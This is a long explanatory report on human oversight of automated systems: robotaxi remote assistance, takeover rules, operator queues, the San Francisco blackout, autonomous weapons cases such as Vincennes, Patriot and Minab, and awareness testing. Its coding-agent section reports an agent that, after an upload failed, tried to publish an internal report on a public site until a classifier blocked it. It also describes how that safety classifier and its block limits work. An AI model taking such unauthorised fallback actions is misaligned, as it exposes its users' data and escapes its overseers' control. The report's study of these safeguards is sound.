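Driverless vehicles use several of these. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants, who advise vehicles from a distance. Aurora (2026) replied that its driverless trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request goes unanswered. Waymo replied that its robotaxis keep driving and making decisions while they wait, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. They pull over if they can't keep a stable connection.

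*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, objects that pulling over assumes the car can reach a safe place without the advice it asked for. Designers of any machine should check whether its fallback depends on the help it is waiting for. For example, a drone that asks for help because it has lost its position can't fly home as a fallback.

Holding is not the same as being in a safe state, though the two are easily confused. A car waiting in the middle of a junction is holding, but it becomes more of a hazard the longer it stays. A car parked at the kerb is in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop where a crash is unlikely.

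Passing the question to someone else works best when the fault lies with one person or one connection, but it can also help when the first answer looks wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigation is still open and has not established why the assistant was wrong. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it. If an answer contradicts what the machine has detected, and waiting would take a few seconds, the machine should keep holding and ask someone else.

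The fallbacks also work in sequence. The drone could hover between the two roofs, which keeps both choices open. If the coordinator hasn't opened the alert within a minute, the drone could call a second coordinator, who would still have three minutes to answer. It wouldn't have to drop the raft until 14:10.

### When no state is safe

An aircraft can't pull over, and its nearest equivalent to a safe state is steady, level flight, which lasts only as long as the fuel. The autopilot on flight 447 had no such state to move to when the speed readings failed, so it disconnected and left the pilots to fly. Handing over like this isn't a fallback if the person isn't ready. Where no safe state exists, the machine has to keep its remaining functions running for longer or alert the person earlier.

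Delay can also cause harm when the choice is a moral one. If the drone hovers until its battery is flat, nobody gets the raft. By the alert's estimates, that means 3.8 expected deaths, compared with 1.8 if the raft goes to A and 2.0 if it goes to B. Because holding is worse than either choice here, the fallback has to send the raft to one of the groups. Somebody therefore has to settle the moral question in advance.

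The drone's fallback follows the rescue service's standing rule. Such a rule can't cover details that its authors didn't foresee. But people with the authority to decide chose it, with time to think, and the public can object to it. Falling back on the machine's own recommendation has neither advantage.

### When a driver does not take over

*UN Regulation No. 157*, issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out what a car with an automated lane keeping system must do when its driver doesn't respond. These systems steer and control speed for long periods on motorway-type roads without further commands, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

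The sequence runs as follows:

1. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

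After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre at once. Before a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver never reacts.

These times date from the original text of June 2020, which limited the systems to 60 km/h. The amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and the minimal risk manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Changing lanes matters because a car that can only stop in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind.

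The car travels much farther during the sequence at higher speeds. At 60 km/h it covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 while braking, about 200 metres in all. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres and then another 163 while braking, more than half a kilometre in all and about three times the range of the Uber test car's radar. For sudden hazards, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself.

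The rule requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver, but according to the evidence on time budgets, some drivers need longer. The rule is still a good one, because if a driver takes 20 seconds to respond, the car will already be slowing down or stopped. The car also doesn't need to detect whether the driver is asleep, ill or watching a film.

### Why one operator for many machines fails suddenly

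A driver has only one car to take over, but remote assistants and people who supervise several AI agents divide their attention among many machines, so each machine may have to wait its turn.

Suppose a request takes one operator 3 minutes on average. Let u be the share of the operator's time that requests take up. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, queueing theory gives

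average wait = handling time × u / (1 − u)

At 10 requests an hour, the operator is busy for 30 minutes in every 60, so u is 0.5 and the average wait is 3 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 3 minutes. At 18 an hour, u is 0.9 and the average wait is 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
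| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Requests rise by 80% between the first row and the third, and the wait becomes nine times as long. If every request took exactly 3 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply. Backlogs also clear slowly. An operator who gets 18 requests an hour and can handle 20 reduces a backlog by only two an hour, so clearing ten extra requests takes about five hours.

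The length of the wait also affects whether a question is worth asking. In the earlier example, asking a good reviewer prevented an expected loss of 18 but added a loss of 5. If each minute of delay adds a loss of 1, asking gives a net gain of 10 after a 3-minute wait and a net loss of 14 after a 27-minute wait. A machine with access to the queue length could use it to decide when to choose its fallback sooner.

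Sharing requests among a large team makes waits much shorter but makes the failure even more abrupt. With 70 operators, each taking 3 minutes per request and busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only about 8 seconds. The team can handle 1,400 requests an hour and is getting 1,260. If requests rise by a quarter, to 1,575, the backlog grows by 175 an hour, and after an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes. Managers watching the waiting time would have had almost no warning.

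These formulas assume that machines need help independently of one another. A storm, a software fault or a power cut can leave hundreds of them needing help at once, so the assumption can fail when demand for help is highest.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

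Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, according to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). They had little trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. The cars were designed to wait for an answer at these junctions, so some stood still. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

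The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some were caused by ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The cars generally pull over when they lose their connection, but this apparently didn't help, because a long queue doesn't count as a lost connection. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, when the fleet was smaller. Waiting a few seconds was cautious for each car then, but it became dangerous for the city when many cars did it at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might mean moving another first. A queue that treats each car's request separately doesn't show which cars are blocking others.

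The backup channel, Waymo's hotline for first responders, failed too. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters at the substation had to move another stalled car. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests that had overwhelmed the main channel.

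SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that it can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut using its records, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unreported. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but didn't clear the cars already on the street.

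Waymo could have acted earlier. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the outage an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it didn't cancel trips at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. But there had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the same hotline without getting an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

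### What changed in 2026

Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. By the end of January, it could mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context at dark traffic lights. A Waymo director said at the March hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance about these lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden jumps in such requests, a triage system for urgent problems and more training for hotline staff.

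This deals with the cause better than hiring alone would. One person confirms that the power is out, instead of hundreds of people confirming one junction each. But a wrong decision now affects every car in the region, and nobody checks the occasional junction that is different.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how often cars ask for help and how many ask at once. All seven companies in Markey's inquiry refused to say how often their vehicles ask, so outsiders can't do the queue calculation for a real fleet. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during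 crises* (2026).

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), from 1 July companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle. Companies must also describe how each vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, and report every car that gets stuck in a traffic lane until someone drives it away, including whether several of their cars stopped at once. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that fleets have two minutes to start leaving an area that officials close off. The 30-second limit protects emergency crews but doesn't apply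 to the cars' own requests, where the December backlog began.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A rule written for blackouts doesn't cover flooding. A general limit on how long a car may stand in a traffic lane before pulling over would apply to causes that nobody has listed, though a flooded street may leave the car nowhere to pull over.

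### When a coding agent's action is blocked

A software agent can usually stop more safely than a vehicle, which might block an ambulance. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier blocks actions that look dangerous and returns the reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Under this approach, which Anthropic calls "deny-and-continue", the agent doesn't wait for a person. The classifier also blocks a small share of harmless actions, but the agent usually needs only one retry when that happens.

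To keep this from going on indefinitely, the system stops the agent and calls the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By August 2026, Anthropic described the same limits as triggering a return to manual approvals, in which the user decides on each action. If the agent is running in a mode with no user to ask, the system ends the run.

The limit of three blocks in a row is unlikely to be reached by chance. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported, three consecutive false blocks would happen about once in 16 million tries if the errors were independent. They are more likely than that because an agent that retries a similar command may trigger the same error. Still, three blocks in a row strongly suggest that the agent keeps attempting something forbidden or that the classifier has misunderstood the task, and a person can resolve either problem. The limit of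 twenty total blocks catches an agent that alternates between acceptable and forbidden steps. A harmless session would reach it through false alarms after about 5,000 actions, so very long jobs will occasionally call the user unnecessarily.

A fallback that an agent considers safer can be worse than the original problem. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. Any fallback a machine devises needs the same check as its original plan.

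Ending an unattended run is a sensible default because nobody is there to be harmed by the delay, but stopping midway can do damage, as when an agent leaves a half-moved database unusable. Designers can reduce this risk by having agents save their progress and arrange the work so that each step leaves the system usable.

### Whether silence means yes or no

Many of these designs depend on whether an unanswered request counts as consent or refusal. It counts as consent when an operator on the loop has a limited time to veto, and as refusal when an operator is in the loop. Claude Code's classifier closely follows the second rule, treating whatever the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

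Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and D the loss from not taking a right action. Roughly, the average loss is q × L if silence counts as consent and (1 − q) × D if it counts as refusal. With q = 0.02 and L = 1,000, consent has an average loss of 20, so refusal is better if D is below about 20.4. D is close to zero for deleting a database table, since the agent can delete it tomorrow, but very large for a raft in rising water.

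The case for treating silence as consent is that it keeps the work moving and saves the operator's attention for objections. In San Francisco, driverless cars would probably have caused much less congestion if they had gone ahead when their requests went unanswered. Waymo later decided that its cars needn't ask in a known blackout, which suggests that most of the confirmations added little. Treating silence as refusal also makes machines easy to disable. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

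The argument for treating silence as refusal is that the machine can't tell from silence what the operator thinks. They may be asleep, overloaded or looking at another screen, and these conditions often coincide with the emergency that prompted the request. If silence counts as consent, an operator with a 27-minute queue approves every request with a shorter deadline without reading it. An agent that sends too many requests, by accident or because an attacker controls it, would then get more of them approved, whereas if silence counted as refusal it would only halt its own work.

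On balance, the machine should treat silence as refusal when an action can't be undone and can wait. Treating silence as consent is reasonable when the action is easy to reverse, when delay does real harm, or when the operator has agreed to that kind of action beforehand. Even then, the machine should have some sign that the request reached a person who could have objected, such as an opened message, because otherwise the operator may have had no chance to veto the action.

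Whichever rule applies, the log should record "no answer" as a separate result. If it records silence as approval, the operator will appear to have agreed to actions they may never have seen.

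## When the decision is to use force

The rescue drone drops its raft if the coordinator doesn't answer in time. An armed drone with the same rule could kill someone whenever its operator was asleep, overloaded or out of radio contact. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, fully autonomous weapons are still rare, and most systems keep an operator in the loop or on the loop. People disagree about what that operator contributes.

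### What the operator has to know, and by when

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. They must also take feasible precautions, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Someone approving a strike therefore needs to know what the target is, how old that information is, who else is there, what the weapon will do to them, and whether anyone can still call off the strike. They also have to think ahead, because the people near a target may change between the time the operator looks and the time the missile lands.

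Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from ground combat, where he led a US Army Ranger platoon. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A camera can find the child, but somebody has to work out what the child is doing.

The time available to decide ranges from seconds to weeks. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, and a missile battery's crew may have about a minute. Planners who put a building on a target list can take weeks.

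### Control and judgment

Campaigners and many governments want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it has no agreed definition. In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's testing and the operators' training must be good enough for them to control it effectively.

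The United States refers to human judgment rather than control. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who switches on a ship's automatic defences for the night has exercised judgment in advance, but may have no control over which objects the system fires at. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further intervention. A weapon can therefore meet the US requirement even if nobody approves the individual attack. Campaigners generally want a person to have control over each attack.

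| Phrase | Who uses it | What it asks of a person | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners, many states | Understand and direct the use of the weapon | How much they must know, and whether control may end at launch |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Judge, at some stage, whether and how to use force | Which person, and at which stage |
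| Context-appropriate human involvement | United Kingdom | Take some part in identifying, selecting and attacking targets | Almost everything else |

The British wording comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022). The US phrase is deliberately vague. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it reissued the directive. Some flexibility is reasonable in a rule that covers both interceptors and bombers, but unless the rule sets a minimum amount of time or information for the person deciding, it is very hard to show that anyone has broken it.

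The directive also requires the operator's display to make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. One exception is for supervised weapons that fire at objects rather than people to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

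### A correct system, misread

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the navy's most advanced combat system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared what the crew remembered with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had been climbing steadily in a civil air corridor and sending a civil identification code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

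The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and seem to have interpreted the readings to fit. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

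The equipment made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in the control room didn't show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts proposed that a change of track number also contributed. Aegis had given the airliner a new number after combining its data with another ship's, and the old number had gone to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data. The operator's picture of the situation would then have differed from the system's, even though the data were accurate and the operator had read them correctly.

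### A mistaken system, believed

Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working. The crew was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with anyone else.

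The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had emphasised fast reactions to general types of threat and given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was set to fire automatically and did so. The directive now requires displays to distinguish the person's actions from the machine's, which addresses this kind of confusion.

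The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That suited a defence against heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units, which the board said gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With three million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce three misidentifications. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, blamed poor vigilance and uncritical trust in the automation, and argued that the army had automated the work without rethinking the operators' job.

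Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Before an attack leaves them with only a minute to decide, operators need to know when their system is likely to be wrong.

### Who over-trusts the machine

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this kind of trust in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an adversary's. After their first answer, some received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as highly competent to some participants and as less competent to others.

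People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge showed the most automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected their choices.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave an officer more credulous than no introduction at all. The evidence is indirect, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Military operators know their equipment much better, but the Patriot crews were trained and still trusted the system too much.

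### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the connection between a drone and its operator, so a drone that needs last-moment approval may be unable to attack. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and explode on impact without further instructions.

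Other drones can look for a target by themselves. Ukraine's Saker Scout searches for predetermined kinds of military target without human confirmation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U does something similar. Losing the link is a much more serious problem for these drones. If a person picked the target beforehand, the drone only has to carry out a decision that may be half a minute old, but if the drone finds the target itself, no person has decided to attack that particular target.

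Outsiders have a hard time telling which of these has happened, because a drone's wreckage doesn't show when its operator lost contact, and armies have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what their weapons can do. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) refers to a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement.

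Much of the AI in the war in Ukraine helps people find targets and does not fire weapons. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, and that people validate the targets. At five minutes per target, checking 12,000 would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours each. A proper check might take half an hour, which would require 150 people. That is a real burden for Ukraine, which is very short of soldiers, but the constraint is staffing rather than human reaction speed.

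### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff select targets and coordinate attacks. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

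On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school's land had once been part of a military compound, but satellite pictures show that walls separated it from the base by 2017 and that it had a soccer pitch and playground markings in 2018.

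Most of what is known about the decision comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said the main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noted the changes to the site as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why.

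Palantir denies that its software was at fault, saying that no evidence implicates it and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. Even if that is right, the operators misunderstood what the software was checking. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added a function that re-reviews intelligence and flags inconsistencies, which is close to what the operators had assumed the software already did.

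The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The officials' account suggests the error was in the records before Maven processed them. It is unclear how Maven ranked the site, how long any reviewer looked at it, and whether better software would have changed the outcome. An approval process with many steps gives little protection if everyone relies on the same wrong entry.

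The target was also a building that had been there for years, so nobody had to identify it in a minute, as the Patriot crew did. The officials blamed cuts to the staff who check for risks to civilians and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one, and no member of the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. If such a review takes an hour per target, a team of ten could cover 1,000 targets in about twelve working days, while one person would need about six months. Whether a review would have caught the mistake is unknown, but these teams' work included looking for signs of civilian use.

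The Pentagon began its inquiry in March. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not released the report in late November. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A UN-appointed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The mission's finding is not a court judgment, and the White House dismissed the UN body behind it.

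The US directive on autonomous weapons may not have applied here, because it excludes systems that aren't weapons, and Maven recommends targets without firing at them. A rule that requires human judgment only for weapons can therefore fail to cover the software that recommends what to strike.

### Should a person approve every attack?

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, considers approval by a person a moral minimum. He argues that machines can't understand the value of a life or answer for a death, so they must never decide who survives, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Some other arguments for leaving a decision to a person also don't depend on how accurate the machine is, but here the person who may die has no say in who decides.

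Ramos supports human judgment partly because of a mistake he made in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but that it should inform the decision, not make it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude and the open ocean, though the Vincennes and Patriot cases suggest that the sky in wartime can be less orderly than this implies. Better technology could weaken his claim that AI can't judge intent, but it would not weaken his point about responsibility.

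Critics reply that at the speed of modern war, approval is often meaningless. Another article in The Cipher Brief argues that there is little point in using the AI if the reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. But checking can take much less effort than searching. Finding 1,000 military sites in a country takes an enormous effort, while noticing a playground in a recent photograph takes a moment, provided the reviewer has the photograph and the time to look at it.

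Requiring approval can also lead to deaths on one's own side. Suppose 40 attack drones will reach a town within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve only 12, so 28 get through. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor therefore destroys incoming drones without approval for each one. Keeping operators close to the front also endangers them, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week.

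This argument is strongest for defence against unmanned machines, where a wrong shot may waste only an interceptor. It is weaker when crewed aircraft are flying in the same area. Patriot was a supervised defensive system firing at targets it had misclassified as missiles, which is the kind of use that the US directive now exempts from senior review. Saving lives on one's own side also does little to settle whether a drone should choose its own targets among people in a town.

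Others would exercise control earlier, by limiting where a weapon may operate, for how long, and what it may attack. The operator's final click then matters less than the decisions before it. Such limits have to be tight, as an example from Just Security shows. A brigade sends a swarm to attack a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes before, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks.

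Delay matters a great deal because the target can move. At 30 km/h, a tank can be anywhere within 10 km after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the radius is 2.5 km and the area about 20 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to a quarter therefore cuts the search area to a sixteenth, which reduces the number of other vehicles the drones might mistake for a target. A limit on target type helps most when the type is distinctive, such as a warship at sea or a working radar, and least when it is "a vehicle" or "a man with a rifle".

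Limits set in advance would not have saved the school, because the missiles hit where and when planners had chosen. People who exercise control in advance rely on old information, so a target record should have an expiry date after which nobody can use it without checking it again.

These positions conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they fit different decisions. When a target is fixed, or when people may be killed and there is time to look, a person with fresh evidence can feasibly approve each attack, and doing so is worth the drawbacks. Against a swarm of incoming drones, it is more realistic to set limits in advance and have a supervisor who can stop the system. The hardest case is a drone that loses its link while searching for people. If the moral minimum applies there, the drone has to abort, and the army has to accept the military disadvantage.

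### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. Their review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

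Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on the rest. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a separate process without the consensus rule. Such a process could produce a stricter treaty sooner, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

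Britain has kept the wording of its policy while debating whether to loosen it. The defence ministry began reviewing its rules in February 2026, and in May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. He said this was consistent with existing policy. After the Geneva conference, another minister, Luke Pollard, told parliament that Britain had joined the consensus and still required context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

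NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April and now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

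In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, about a year before the Geneva experts' mandate runs out.

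## Testing whether the person's judgement counts, and who answers for it

Governments that argue over who should approve an attack assume that this person would sometimes stop a bad one. Any organisation that relies on operators can test this assumption by checking what they know, seeing whether they catch errors, and comparing the results with what the machine would have achieved alone.

### Freezing the exercise to ask what the operator knows

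Asking operators how aware they feel is a poor test, because people are bad judges of their own awareness. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, asks them questions that have right answers:

1. Researchers break the operator's job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the facts each decision depends on.
2. They turn those facts into short, clear questions covering all three levels of awareness.
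3. The operator works through a realistic simulation. At a moment the operator can't predict, the researchers freeze it and hide the displays.
4. The operator answers a batch of questions from memory.
5. The simulation resumes, and the researchers freeze it again later.
6. They mark the answers against the simulator's record of what was true at each freeze.

In a flood exercise with the rescue drone, the questions might be "How many people are on the car roof?" (perceiving), "Which group is in greater danger?" (understanding) and "What will the drone do at 14:10 if you don't answer?" (looking ahead).

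In the flight-simulator study *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions while the simulation was frozen, which happened six times for up to five minutes each. They had to turn away from the displays to write their answers. The researchers added up the correct answers to get a single score, which is convenient but can hide where a pilot's awareness is weak. Two pilots with 25 right answers each may differ greatly in their awareness if one of them missed every question about what would happen next.

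The same method can test what people know about a machine. For each version of a search task, *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* used eight questions about what a rescue robot was doing and deciding.

### Scoring shared awareness

To score shared awareness, researchers put the same questions to both parties, limited to facts that both need, and compare the answers with each other and with the truth. For a machine, they can take the answers from its data at the moment of the freeze. Suppose the drone exercise produced these results:

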